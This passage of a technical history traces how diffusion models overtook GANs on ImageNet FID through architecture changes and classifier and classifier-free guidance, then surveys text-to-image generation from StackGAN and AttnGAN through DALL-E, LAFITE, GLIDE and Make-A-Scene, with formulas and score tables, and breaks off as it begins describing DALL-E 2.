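DDPM scored 3.17 on CIFAR-10 in June 2020, slightly better than the 3.26 of a StyleGAN2 variant that also trained without labels. Diffusion's score had fallen by 87% in about eleven months, its fastest improvement. Much of that came from simplifying the loss. The loss derived from probability theory gives a lot of weight to removing barely visible noise, and the noise-predicting network scored 13.51 with it. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights, which shifted training towards very noisy images, and the score fell to 3.17.

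DDPM did less well against GANs on larger images. Its 256-pixel images of bedrooms were about as good as those from progressive growing, a GAN method that was by then more than two years old.

Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, applied the method to ImageNet that February. They found that DDPM's schedule added noise to small images too quickly, so the sampler could skip up to a fifth of its steps without making the FID much worse. A cosine schedule, which adds noise more gradually, cut the FID at 64×64 pixels from 31.3 to 27.0 after 200,000 training iterations. Training a closely related version seven and a half times as long cut its FID from 28.0 to 19.2. They also trained the network to predict how much randomness to add at each sampling step, which allowed good samples in as few as 50 steps, where DDPM had needed hundreds.

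The sample quality of Improved DDPM rose smoothly with model size and training compute, so there was good reason to expect further gains. In Dhariwal and Nichol's later comparison, Improved DDPM scored 2.92 at 64 pixels, against 4.06 for a BigGAN-deep that they trained themselves because none existed at that size. Diffusion had therefore passed this GAN at 64 pixels by February 2021. At 256 pixels, Improved DDPM was still far behind, with 12.26 against BigGAN-deep's 6.95.

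### Borrowing from GANs

Three months later, the same two OpenAI researchers, Dhariwal and Nichol, closed that gap. They suspected that GANs led for two reasons that had little to do with adversarial training: researchers had spent years refining GAN architectures, and GANs could give up variety to make each image better. They set out to give diffusion models both advantages.

"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" started from a network that reached an FID of 13.21 at 128×128 pixels after 1.2 million training iterations, and changed its architecture piece by piece.

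| Change to the network | Effect on FID |
|---|---|
| More layers, fewer channels | −0.48 |
| Four attention heads instead of one | −0.82 |
| Attention at three resolutions instead of one | −0.66 |
| BigGAN's blocks for enlarging and shrinking features | −1.21 |
| Rescaled residual connections | +0.25 |
| Chosen combination | −3.00 |

In "Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis", the largest single gain came from a component borrowed from BigGAN. The final model left out the extra layers because a wider network reached the same quality in less time. In a separate test, using the step number and class label to rescale the signals in each block, instead of simply adding them in, lowered the FID from 15.08 to 13.06.

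With its new architecture, the model beat StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 on the single-subject datasets, where it had no labels to use. It scored 1.90 against 2.35 on bedrooms, 2.57 against 3.84 on horses, and 5.57 against 7.25 on cats. But on ImageNet at 256 pixels it scored 10.94, only a little better than Improved DDPM and still well behind BigGAN-deep.

### Classifier guidance

Diffusion models also lacked an equivalent of truncation. Turning down the random noise during sampling makes their pictures smooth and blurry, so Dhariwal and Nichol used a second network, a classifier, to pull each image towards its category.

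The method follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of a noisy image $x_t$ given the label $y$ is proportional to the probability of the image times the probability that a classifier would give it that label:

$$p(x_t \mid y) \propto p(x_t)\,p(y \mid x_t)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient with respect to the pixels then gives

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

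The diffusion network already supplies the first term on the right, because its predicted noise is the gradient in disguise: $\nabla \log p(x_t) = -\epsilon_\theta(x_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The classifier supplies the second, which is the direction in which to change each pixel to make the label more likely. Substituting and rearranging gives a corrected noise prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

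The sampler then runs as before, with $\hat\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon_\theta$. For samplers that add fresh noise at each step, Dhariwal and Nichol derived a version that shifts the average of the next image by a similar amount. It works if the classifier's log-probability is nearly linear over one step. In either case, the classifier has to be trained on noisy images, since it is applied to noisy images for most of the sampling process.

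Bayes' rule corresponds to a scale $s$ of 1. In early tests with a diffusion model trained without labels, this scale produced images that the classifier gave about a 50% chance of belonging to the right category, but they didn't look as if they did. Increasing $s$ fixed this. A larger scale has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power $s$. Suppose the classifier gives one candidate image a 90% chance of being a corgi and another 60%. A scale of 1 favours the first by a factor of 1.5. At a scale of 10, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the model is likely to produce only the most unmistakable corgis.

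The cost in variety shows up in two further measures. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones in the network's feature space, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones. These are the scores at 256 pixels for the diffusion model that also received labels directly:

| Generator | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
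| Diffusion, scale 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion, scale 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

At a guidance scale of 10, the diffusion model was much like BigGAN-deep, producing convincing images with little variety. Its best FID came at an intermediate scale.

### Guidance without a classifier

The FID and the Inception Score both rely on an image classifier, which raised the suspicion that a sampler following a classifier's gradients might have achieved these results simply by fooling classifiers, just as carefully chosen noise can make one label a panda as a gibbon. Ho and Salimans (2022) tested this in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* by removing the classifier. A short version of their paper had appeared at a workshop in 2021.

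They trained one network to do two jobs. Most of the time it received the label, but at random intervals they replaced the label with a blank, so it also learned to denoise without knowing the category. Bayes' rule, read in the other direction, then provides a classifier for free. The probability of the label given the image is proportional to $p(x_t \mid y)/p(x_t)$, and the gradient of its logarithm is

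$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\Big[\epsilon(x_t, y) - \epsilon(x_t)\Big]$$

This is just the difference between the two noise predictions, rescaled. Adding $w$ times this term to the labelled prediction, as in classifier guidance, gives

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

With $w = 0$ there is no guidance. Larger values exaggerate whatever the label changes about the prediction.

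Take the noisy pixel from before, with a value of 0.20 at step 207. Suppose the network predicts noise of −0.5 when told to draw a golden retriever and −0.3 when told nothing. With $w = 2$, the guided prediction is 3 × (−0.5) − 2 × (−0.3) = −0.9. The clean pixel that each prediction implies is the noisy value minus 0.6 times the noise, all divided by 0.8:

- without the label, 0.475;
- with the label, 0.625;
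- with guidance, 0.925.

The label makes the pixel brighter, and guidance makes it brighter still. At $w = 4$ the estimate would be 1.225, which is above the value for white, so guidance can overshoot.

The sampler moves the pixel only slightly toward 0.925. At this step $\beta_t$ is about 0.0042, so the formula moves the pixel from 0.200 to 0.207, whereas the labelled prediction alone would have moved it to 0.204. The sampler then adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.065. The noise is much larger than the shift, but it is as likely to darken the pixel as to brighten it, while guidance can push it in the same direction for hundreds of steps.

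Ho and Salimans varied $w$ and got a trade-off between FID and Inception Score similar to the one from classifier guidance. This largely answers the suspicion, because their formula uses no classifier's gradient. They cautioned that the derivation assumes exact noise predictions, and that the difference between a real network's two estimates may not be the gradient of any classifier. The method also requires two runs of the network per step. Its practical advantage proved larger than its theoretical one, because a caption can replace the label, as it did in GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen.

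### The scores of May 2021 and what they cost

Dhariwal and Nichol's system can also work in two stages, in which one diffusion model generates a small picture and a second, trained to turn shrunken photographs back into large ones, enlarges it. With guidance on the small picture, this lowered the FID at 256 pixels from 4.59 to 3.94. The table compares their results with the earlier record. Most of the BigGAN-deep figures differ slightly from those in its own paper because Dhariwal and Nichol measured it again with the code they used for their own models.

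| Model | Date | Type | 64 px | 128 px | 256 px | 512 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN-projection | early 2018 | GAN | – | 27.62 | – | – |
| SAGAN | May 2018 | GAN | – | 18.65 | – | – |
| BigGAN-deep | 2018–19 | GAN | 4.06 | 6.02 | 6.95 | 8.43 |
| LOGAN | Dec 2019 | GAN | – | 3.36 | – | – |
| Improved DDPM | Feb 2021 | diffusion | 2.92 | – | 12.26 | – |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, unguided | May 2021 | diffusion | 2.07 | 5.91 | 10.94 | 23.24 |
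| The same with guidance | May 2021 | diffusion | – | 2.97 | 4.59 | 7.72 |
| Guidance and upsampling | May 2021 | diffusion | – | – | 3.94 | 3.85 |

Training the diffusion model that scored 4.59 took 962 V100-days (days of work for one Nvidia V100 chip). Dhariwal and Nichol estimated 128 to 256 V100-days for BigGAN-deep at the same image size, converting from rough figures for Google's own chips. Taken alone, this comparison would suggest that diffusion won by using four to seven times as much computing.

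The smaller runs in "Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" suggest that extra compute widened diffusion's lead over BigGAN-deep but didn't create it. At 256 pixels, a two-stage diffusion model that used 126 V100-days reached an FID of 4.93, beating BigGAN-deep's 6.95 with about the same compute or less. At 128 pixels, a diffusion model scored 5.67 with 63 V100-days, while BigGAN-deep scored 6.02 with 64 to 128. At 512 pixels, diffusion scored 7.59 with 198 V100-days, and BigGAN-deep scored 8.43 with 256 to 512.

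Generating images was still slow. Most of these scores required 250 steps per image, though a guided model limited to 25 steps scored 5.44 at 256 pixels, which also beat BigGAN-deep.

### A fast climb past a record that had stalled

At 256 pixels, the best diffusion FID fell from 12.26 to 3.94 in three months, and most of the improvement came from guidance. Google's SR3, another diffusion model, had reached 11.30 in April, and Dhariwal and Nichol's new architecture lowered the score to 10.94. Adding guidance lowered it to 4.59. Steady engineering had brought diffusion close to BigGAN-deep at 256 and 512 pixels, but Dhariwal and Nichol's models needed guidance, a change in how to sample from them, to beat it. With upsampling alone they scored 7.49 and 9.96, worse than BigGAN-deep at both sizes.

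The record improved less than diffusion models' own scores did. The best score at 256 pixels fell by 43% over the more than two years between BigGAN-deep and May 2021. At 128 pixels, where LOGAN had already improved the GAN record, guided diffusion lowered it by only 12%. The largest and fastest fall in the series was the 69% drop from SAGAN to BigGAN-deep, both GANs, in 2018. These percentages don't measure how many years of progress each jump represents. On these figures, though, diffusion models caught up quickly with a record that had stalled at the larger sizes, rather than suddenly improving one that was still falling.

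Dhariwal and Nichol judged random samples from BigGAN-deep and their best diffusion model to be of similar visual quality, and BigGAN-deep had higher precision. But the diffusion model's samples were more varied. They included close-ups of ostrich heads, flamingos standing alone, cheeseburgers facing different ways, and tench, a fish that anglers like to pose with, without a person holding them. A person looking at one picture at a time would not see this variety, but it matters a great deal for a system that has to draw whatever users type.

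### Cascades, StyleGAN-XL and the scores of 2026

Other groups soon extended the two-stage approach. In a cascade, a base model generates a small image and a series of diffusion models enlarges it, one step each. The base model mainly determines what is in the picture and where, while the later models mainly add texture. Ho and Salimans report that Google's cascaded diffusion models, also from 2021, beat BigGAN-deep too.

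In early 2022, a GAN retook the lead on ImageNet. StyleGAN-XL scaled up the design behind the StyleGAN face generators to cover the whole dataset, ending diffusion's first lead after less than a year. DALL-E 2 appeared shortly afterward, so the enthusiasm for diffusion models in 2022 can't have rested on their ImageNet scores alone.

Diffusion and its close relatives have since moved well ahead. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* (Xu and Wang, 2026) collects scores at 256 pixels. DiT, which replaced the usual convolutional network in diffusion models with a transformer, scored 2.27. A later model trained to match the features of a separate image-recognition network reached 1.42, and GenFirst, from 2026, reached 0.97. All of these still take many steps per picture. Some use flow matching, a variant in which the network learns a direction from noise to image instead of predicting the noise.

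GANs have also lost most of their speed advantage. W-Flow, the model in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), scores 1.29 with a single run of its network, and a small version with 133 million parameters scores 1.52. Xu and Wang's model takes three runs to score 1.11. They first train it to imitate a many-step flow-matching model, then refine it against a discriminator that learns to tell its output from real images. The second stage is GAN training, which is therefore still used to refine models related to diffusion models.

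The lowest scores come from generators that train on the metric. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, used FID as a training loss. Calculating FID takes tens of thousands of images, too many to process in one training step, so their method keeps running averages of the statistics and adjusts the network using only the newest batch. Their one-step generator scores 0.72, and a second method of this kind has matched it. That is better than the 1.68 scored by real ImageNet photographs the models never trained on, although people can still easily tell the generated pictures from real ones.

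## Text-to-image from StackGAN to the first DALL-E, 2016–2021

A caption is much harder to illustrate than an ImageNet label because it can specify the colours and positions of several objects. From 2015 to early 2021, researchers mostly used GANs trained on small sets of captioned pictures. The GANs' scores had just improved sharply when the first DALL-E arrived and researchers began switching to a different test.

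### From 32 to 256 pixels

Ramesh and colleagues, who built the first DALL-E, trace modern work on text-to-image generation to alignDRAW, which Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues introduced in *Generating Images from Captions with Attention* (2015). alignDRAW built each image patch by patch, recalculating at each step how much weight to give each word of the caption. It was not a GAN, but its results were blurry, so the team used a GAN to sharpen them afterwards.

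Mansimov and colleagues' model generated pictures only 32 pixels wide, about the size of a desktop icon. When they asked for a green school bus, they got something green that resembled one, although every school bus mentioned in the training captions was yellow. They also got reasonable pictures of a stop sign flying through the sky, but they often couldn't tell whether an animal was meant to be a cat or a dog. The model could therefore combine familiar things in new ways, though crudely, more than six years before DALL-E 2.

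Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, trained a GAN on captions. A text encoder, the network that turns a caption into numbers, supplied a vector to both the generator and the discriminator. This alone doesn't make the generator follow the caption. A discriminator that sees only real photographs with their own captions and generated pictures can do well by judging realism and ignoring the text. Reed and colleagues therefore added real photographs with the wrong captions, which the discriminator also had to reject. It learned to raise

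$$\log s_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log(1-s_w) + \log(1-s_f)\right]$$

where $s_r$ is its score for a real image with the right caption, $s_w$ for a real image with a wrong caption, and $s_f$ for a generated image. Suppose a discriminator ignores captions and gives every real image 0.9 and every fake 0.1. Its total is −1.31. If it learns to give mismatched photographs 0.1 as well, the total rises to −0.21. Once the discriminator checks captions, the generator has to match them too.

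This GAN drew plausible birds and flowers at 64 by 64 pixels, though usually without clear beaks or eyes. In *StackGAN* (2016), Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that adding layers to reach 256 pixels produced nonsense, so they split the job between two GANs. The first drew a 64-pixel sketch with rough shapes and colours, and the second used the sketch and the caption to produce a 256-pixel picture, correcting mistakes in the sketch. They also added a little randomness to each caption's vector, because a small dataset leaves large gaps between captions. On birds, the full model had an Inception Score of 3.70. The score fell to 3.31 without this randomness, and to 3.45 when only the first GAN received the caption.

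The original StackGAN paper has no FID, but *StackGAN++* (2017), the same team's follow-up, gives StackGAN a score of 74.05 on MS-COCO, worse than the 60.62 of Reed and colleagues' GAN. Yet people who ranked the two systems' pictures preferred StackGAN's, giving them an average rank of 1.18 against 1.82. The difference in image size explains much of the discrepancy. When the team shrank StackGAN's pictures to 64 pixels, its FID fell to 33.88.

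### Connecting words to parts of the picture

StackGAN squeezed each caption into a single vector, which loses detail. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *AttnGAN*, kept a separate vector for every word and used attention to decide which words mattered for each region of the picture. If $h_j$ describes region $j$ of the unfinished picture and $e_i$ is the vector for word $i$, the region receives

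$$c_j = \sum_i \beta_{j,i}\,e_i, \qquad \beta_{j,i} = \frac{\exp(h_j \cdot e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(h_j \cdot e_k)}$$

The weights $\beta$ add up to 1. For example, if the caption is "red bird flying" and the product $h_j \cdot e_i$ for a region on the bird's wing is 2 for "red" and 0 for the other words, "red" gets a weight of 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. AttnGAN computed these weights twice, when going from 64 to 128 pixels and from 128 to 256.

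Xu and colleagues also trained a separate network to judge how well captions and pictures matched, and rewarded the generator for high scores. They then had this network pick each generated bird's caption from 100 candidates. For an early version of AttnGAN, it picked the right one 10% of the time without the matching reward and 59% with it. The test favors the method, because the same network was used to train the generator and to score its pictures. Google researchers later noted that many GANs scored well above real photographs on this test. AttnGAN also sometimes drew birds with several heads.

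A staged generator depends heavily on its first sketch. *DM-GAN* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2019) tried to make the later stages better at repairing a bad one. Its network stores the caption's words in a memory, giving more weight to words that seem relevant to the sketch. Each region of the image then reads from this memory, and a learned gate controls how much the result replaces the region's existing features. The FID on birds fell from AttnGAN's 23.98 to 16.09, but on MS-COCO it fell only from 35.49 to 32.64.

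In *DF-GAN*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2020) replaced the stages with one generator that produces a 256-pixel image directly, because they thought stacked generators produced fuzzy shapes with details added on top. At every scale, small networks turn the caption's vector into a multiplier $\gamma$ and an offset $\theta$ for each channel of features, so that a value $x$ becomes $\gamma x + \theta$. DF-GAN got a better FID than AttnGAN with 19 million parameters, compared with AttnGAN's 230 million, so the gains of this period didn't come only from larger networks.

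The biggest improvement came from XMC-GAN, which Zhang, Koh and colleagues described in *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (2021). They used a contrastive loss, which works like a matching exercise. For a picture $x_i$ and its caption $s_i$ in a batch, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(x_i, s_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(x_i, s_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\cos$ measures how closely the vectors for a picture and a caption align, and $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences count. The loss is low only if the picture fits its own caption better than it fits the other captions in the batch. A vague picture that suits any caption equally well gets a high loss.

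The team applied the same idea to image regions and words, and to generated and real pictures with the same caption. In a reduced version of the network, the FID was 39.28 with no contrastive loss, 19.25 with the sentence loss, 14.25 with the word loss added, and 11.93 with all the contrastive losses. The full-sized network scored 9.33.

Human raters also preferred XMC-GAN. Five raters ranked its pictures against those from three other recent GANs for each of 1,000 captions. XMC-GAN came first in 77.3% of the rankings for realism and 74.1% of those for matching the caption. The runner-up, OP-GAN, came first in about 10% of each.

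### The COCO-trained record

The table lists these results in order, with the scores of models trained on MS-COCO. Many of the scores come from other teams' papers. Xu and colleagues reported no FID for AttnGAN, so Zhu and colleagues calculated its 35.49 from the released weights. DF-GAN's 21.42 comes from a comparison in *LAFITE*, which introduced a later GAN. The last column shows another published score where there is one.

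| Generator | Paper | COCO-trained FID | Other published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackGAN | Dec 2016 | 74.05 | 33.88 (shrunk to 64 pixels) |
| AttnGAN | Nov 2017 | 35.49 | 33.10 |
| DM-GAN | Apr 2019 | 32.64 | 27.34 |
| DF-GAN | Aug 2020 | 21.42 | 19.32 |
| XMC-GAN | Jan 2021 | 9.33 | – |
| LAFITE | Nov 2021 | 8.12 | – |

Small differences in this table mean little. DM-GAN's two scores differ by 5.3 points, more than the improvement over AttnGAN that Zhu and colleagues measured. DF-GAN's 19.32 comes from a later revision of its own paper.

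The fall to 9.33 is much too large to be noise of this kind. XMC-GAN cut the FID by 56% five months after DF-GAN, whereas the previous cut, of 34%, had taken 16 months. So a GAN sharply lowered the record for COCO-trained models more than a year before DALL-E 2. However, raters later preferred Parti's pictures to XMC-GAN's by a wide margin.

Progress looks very different when measured by Inception Score. AttnGAN made the big jump on MS-COCO, from 9.58 to 25.89. Another GAN, CP-GAN, scored 52.73, far above the 34.88 for real photographs, even though its FID was a poor 55.82 and raters seldom ranked its images first. By 2020, Tao and colleagues no longer trusted the Inception Score on MS-COCO and left it out of their comparison.

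All these GANs were trained on small datasets. The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 pictures, 8,855 of them for training. The flower dataset has 8,189, with 7,034 for training. MS-COCO, the largest, has about 82,000 training pictures, with five captions for each.

### DALL-E's picture tokens

Ramesh and colleagues wondered whether small datasets and models were holding the field back. OpenAI announced DALL-E, the model they built in response, in January 2021 and released the paper in February. DALL-E was trained on 250 million image-text pairs, about 3,000 times the number of training images in MS-COCO, and had 12 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as XMC-GAN.

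DALL-E's main network is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and it handles a picture as a sequence. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, which would make the sequence far too long, so the team first trained a smaller network to compress pictures. Its encoder turns each picture into DALL-E's 32-by-32 grid of tokens, which makes the sequence 192 times shorter, and its decoder turns the grid back into pixels. Each token takes 13 bits to store, so the grid fits into about 1.7 kilobytes.

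Gradient-based training needs quantities that change smoothly, but choosing one token out of 8,192 is all-or-nothing. While this compressor is being trained, its encoder therefore passes on a weighted mixture of tokens. Ramesh and colleagues gradually sharpened the mixture until it was close to a single choice.

The transformer then learns from sequences that consist of up to 256 text tokens followed by 1,024 picture tokens. It estimates the probability of each token from all the earlier ones:

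$$p(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

To make a picture, the user supplies the text tokens. The transformer calculates a probability for each of the 8,192 possible first picture tokens, and the program draws one at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the sequence. The process repeats until 1,024 tokens fill the grid, and the decoder then converts the grid into pixels.

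DALL-E therefore finishes the top of the picture before it starts the bottom, whereas a diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step. Ramesh and colleagues used this order to fill in the top 15 rows of the grid with a photograph of a cat and ask for the same cat as a sketch on the bottom. DALL-E drew a similar-looking cat, although it hadn't been trained specifically for this.

The model's size made it difficult to train. Its parameters took up 24 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes of memory on each chip, so the team had to spread them over eight chips. To save memory, they stored most numbers in a 16-bit format, which rounds very small training signals to zero. They wrote that the hardest part of the project was keeping training stable in this format beyond a billion parameters.

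The last step was to rank the 512 candidates for each caption with CLIP and pick the best. Most of the benefit came from the first 32 candidates, and further ones helped less and less. Hobbyists soon used CLIP to steer other image generators.

DALL-E could draw things that the earlier GANs could not have learned from images of birds and street scenes, such as a tapir made of accordion. It did not reliably match descriptions to objects. When prompted for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put sweaters on both animals or drew the hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog.

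### Better ratings without a better FID

Five people compared each DALL-E picture with one that DF-GAN had made from the same MS-COCO caption. The majority found DALL-E's picture more realistic in 90.0% of the comparisons and a better match to the caption in 93.3%, even though only DF-GAN had trained on MS-COCO's captions.

Two features of the test make DALL-E's lead look larger, though. First, deciding each comparison by majority vote magnifies the raters' preference. If every rater independently chose DALL-E 75% of the time, it would win about 90% of the five-person votes. Second, each DALL-E picture was the one CLIP scored highest out of 512, and the paper mentions no such selection for DF-GAN. The ratings therefore measure DALL-E and CLIP together, with a lot of extra computing per picture.

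DALL-E did not set a record on FID. Ramesh and colleagues put it within 2 points of the best of three earlier GANs, but *LAFITE* lists its score as 27.50, which is 6 points worse than the usual figure for DF-GAN. The gaps differ most likely because DF-GAN did worse when Ramesh and colleagues measured it themselves. They didn't include XMC-GAN, whose FID of 9.33 was far better than DALL-E's or DF-GAN's.

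The compression explains part of the gap between the ratings and the FID. Turning a picture into tokens and back can blur a cat's fur or lose thin lines and lettering. When Ramesh and colleagues slightly blurred both the real and the generated pictures before calculating the FID, DALL-E had the best score by about 6 points, and stronger blurring tended to widen its lead. DALL-E was apparently better at shapes and layout but worse at fine texture, and the raters seem to have cared more about the shapes.

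DALL-E's breadth didn't help much with specialised subjects such as the birds in CUB, where it trailed the best GAN, which had trained on that dataset, by nearly 40 points. Ramesh and colleagues suggested extra training on such data but left it for later work.

### A new test, and a gap in the record

Zero-shot testing suited DALL-E, which had been trained on so many captioned pictures that it had no particular need to train on MS-COCO. Later large models, such as the 4-billion-parameter CogView, were tested the same way. The change was reasonable, but its timing makes progress harder to measure in years, because the record for COCO-trained models had just fallen steeply and the zero-shot record was starting from scratch.

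LAFITE, from November 2021, is useful because it has a score on both. It is a GAN based on StyleGAN2, and its main purpose was to learn text-to-image generation from pictures without captions. CLIP gives a picture and its caption similar vectors, so the picture's own vector, with some noise added, can stand in for the missing caption's:

$$h' \propto f(x) + \xi\,\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\epsilon\rVert}$$

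Here $f(x)$ is CLIP's vector for picture $x$, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\xi$ sets how much noise to add. Trained on MS-COCO's pictures without captions, LAFITE scored 18.04, better than DF-GAN's score with captions. Trained with captions, it reached 8.12, the best score up to then for a model trained on MS-COCO.

That score depends heavily on data from outside MS-COCO. LAFITE had an FID of 29.55 with RoBERTa, a text encoder trained only on text, in place of CLIP. Using CLIP's text encoder lowered the FID to 15.97, and also using CLIP to score the generated pictures during training lowered it to 8.12. CLIP had been trained on 400 million image-text pairs. XMC-GAN had likewise relied on a language network and an image classifier that others had trained on much larger collections. By 2021, a system described as "COCO-trained" could include components trained on other data, and some of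 the late improvement in that record came from this large-scale training.

For its zero-shot test, LAFITE trained on 3.3 million captioned pictures and reached an FID of 26.94, slightly better than DALL-E's 27.50. It had only 75 million trainable parameters and ran on four chips. Zero-shot FID therefore improved by about 2% between February and November 2021. OpenAI's diffusion model GLIDE appeared a month later, so there was less than a year of zero-shot scores to compare it with.

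The published scores don't show whether DALL-E was better or worse than the best GAN of its time, because the ratio between zero-shot and COCO-trained FID varies by model. LAFITE's zero-shot FID was 3.3 times its COCO-trained one, while Parti's was only 2.2 times its score after extra training on MS-COCO. Dividing DALL-E's 27.50 by these ratios gives about 8, which would have beaten XMC-GAN's 9.33, or about 12, which would have been much worse.

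## GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen, December 2021 to May 2022

LAFITE's zero-shot record lasted about a month. In December 2021, OpenAI published GLIDE, a diffusion model that scored 12.24, less than half of LAFITE's 26.94. Three more systems lowered the score further by May 2022. GLIDE probably made the largest single improvement, although the last two systems, DALL-E 2 and Imagen, became much more famous.

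| System | Published | Type | Captioned training pictures | Zero-shot FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | Feb 2021 | autoregressive | 250 million | 27.50 |
| LAFITE | Nov 2021 | GAN | 3.3 million | 26.94 |
| GLIDE | Dec 2021 | diffusion | 250 million | 12.24 |
| Make-A-Scene | Mar 2022 | autoregressive | 35 million | 11.84 |
| DALL-E 2 | Apr 2022 | diffusion | 250 million | 10.39 |
| Imagen | May 2022 | diffusion | 860 million | 7.27 |

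The first score is uncertain. Saharia and colleagues list DALL-E at 17.89. If that figure is right, GLIDE cut the record by 32%, about as much as Imagen did (30%).

### GLIDE

*GLIDE* mostly combines existing parts. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) took the network that had generated 64-pixel ImageNet pictures earlier that year, widened it to 2.3 billion parameters, and added a text encoder with another 1.2 billion. The encoder turns a caption into a series of vectors, one per token. The last vector replaces the category label, and the whole series also feeds into the network's attention layers, so each part of the picture can draw on individual words. A second diffusion model, with 1.5 billion parameters, enlarges the result to 256 pixels.

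After the main training run, the team trained the network a little longer with 20% of the captions replaced by empty text. This let the model use classifier-free guidance with captions instead of category labels. At the setting raters liked best, the sampler triples the difference the caption makes to the predicted noise.

Nichol and colleagues also tried CLIP guidance, which changes the picture at each step in the direction that raises CLIP's score for how well it matches the caption. This produced much higher CLIP scores than classifier-free guidance, but people preferred the classifier-free pictures, both for realism and for matching the caption. The team suspected that CLIP guidance was finding pictures that CLIP scored too highly.

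To see whether the large model was worth training, they compared it with a 300-million-parameter version. The table gives Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated side.

| Model | Guidance | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | no | −131.8 | −136.4 |
| 300 million | yes | 28.2 | 70.9 |
| 3.5 billion | no | −23.9 | −27.1 |
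| 3.5 billion | yes | 133.0 | 140.5 |

Guidance raised the small model's photorealism rating by 160 points, while increasing the parameter count almost twelvefold raised it by 108. The small model with guidance was rated higher than the large model without it. The large model still handled harder prompts better, since the small one often attached descriptions to the wrong objects.

### An equal-compute comparison with DALL-E

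OpenAI trained GLIDE on the same dataset as the first DALL-E, with roughly the same amount of computing. Comparing the two therefore comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the change in method, though OpenAI's researchers had also gained most of a year of experience by then.

Raters saw a picture from each model and chose the more realistic one or the one that better matched the caption. Each figure below comes from 1,000 comparisons, and a tie counts as half a win. DALL-E has a temperature setting that controls how often it picks unlikely tokens, and the figures are for the temperature at which it did better.

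| Conditions | GLIDE preferred, photorealism | GLIDE preferred, caption match |
|---|---|---|
| No selection of pictures | 84% | 80% |
| CLIP picks DALL-E's best pictures | 87% | 69% |
| The same, with GLIDE's pictures blurred | 66% | 61% |

Using CLIP to select among DALL-E's candidate images improved how well they matched captions but not how realistic they looked. GLIDE outperformed DALL-E without any such selection. It took 15 seconds to generate an image on one A100, a data-centre chip, which was slow compared with a GAN.

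The last row controls for DALL-E's blurry decoder. Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's pictures through the compressor that DALL-E uses to turn pictures into tokens and back, so both sets lost fine detail in the same way. GLIDE still won, but its win rate for realism fell from 87% to 66%. In Elo terms, its lead shrank from about 330 points to about 115, a drop of roughly two thirds. Much of what raters disliked about DALL-E therefore came from its compressor, and a better compressor could fix that while keeping generation autoregressive.

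GLIDE could also edit pictures, because the team trained it to fill in erased parts. A user could start with "a cozy living room" and add a painting of a corgi, then a coffee table, then a vase. GLIDE failed on some unusual requests, including a cat with eight legs and a mouse hunting a lion.

OpenAI released only a 300-million-parameter version of GLIDE, trained on a dataset from which it had removed pictures of people, so few outsiders could try the larger model that had beaten DALL-E.

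### Make-A-Scene

The next record came from *Make-A-Scene*, an autoregressive transformer with 4 billion parameters that researchers at Meta described in March 2022. It places 256 tokens between the caption's tokens and the picture's. These tokens describe a rough map of the scene, showing which areas are sky, grass or a person. The model can generate this map, or a user can sketch it. The team used a sketch to generate a plausible picture of a mouse hunting a lion.

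They also adapted guidance to transformers. The model calculates its scores for the next token twice, once with the caption and once without, and exaggerates the difference. When they trained on MS-COCO, adding guidance lowered the FID from 14.45 to 7.55, which beat LAFITE's record for COCO-trained models.

Without MS-COCO in the transformer's training data, the FID was 11.84. That may not be purely zero-shot, because *Make-A-Scene* lists MS-COCO among the datasets used to train its compressors. Still, an autoregressive model with guidance slightly beat GLIDE's FID after training on a seventh as many captioned pictures. Guidance therefore probably deserves a good part of the credit that usually goes to diffusion. However, no human evaluation compares the two models, and a difference of 0.4 points is weak evidence of how their pictures looked.

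### How DALL-E 2 turns a caption into a picture

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) call the method unCLIP because it runs CLIP's image encoder in reverse. CLIP turns a picture into a vector of 1,024 numbers that captures its content and style but leaves out many details. DALL-E 2 first generates such a vector from the caption, then generates a picture to match the vector.

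The probability of a picture $x$ given a caption $y$ splits into two parts:

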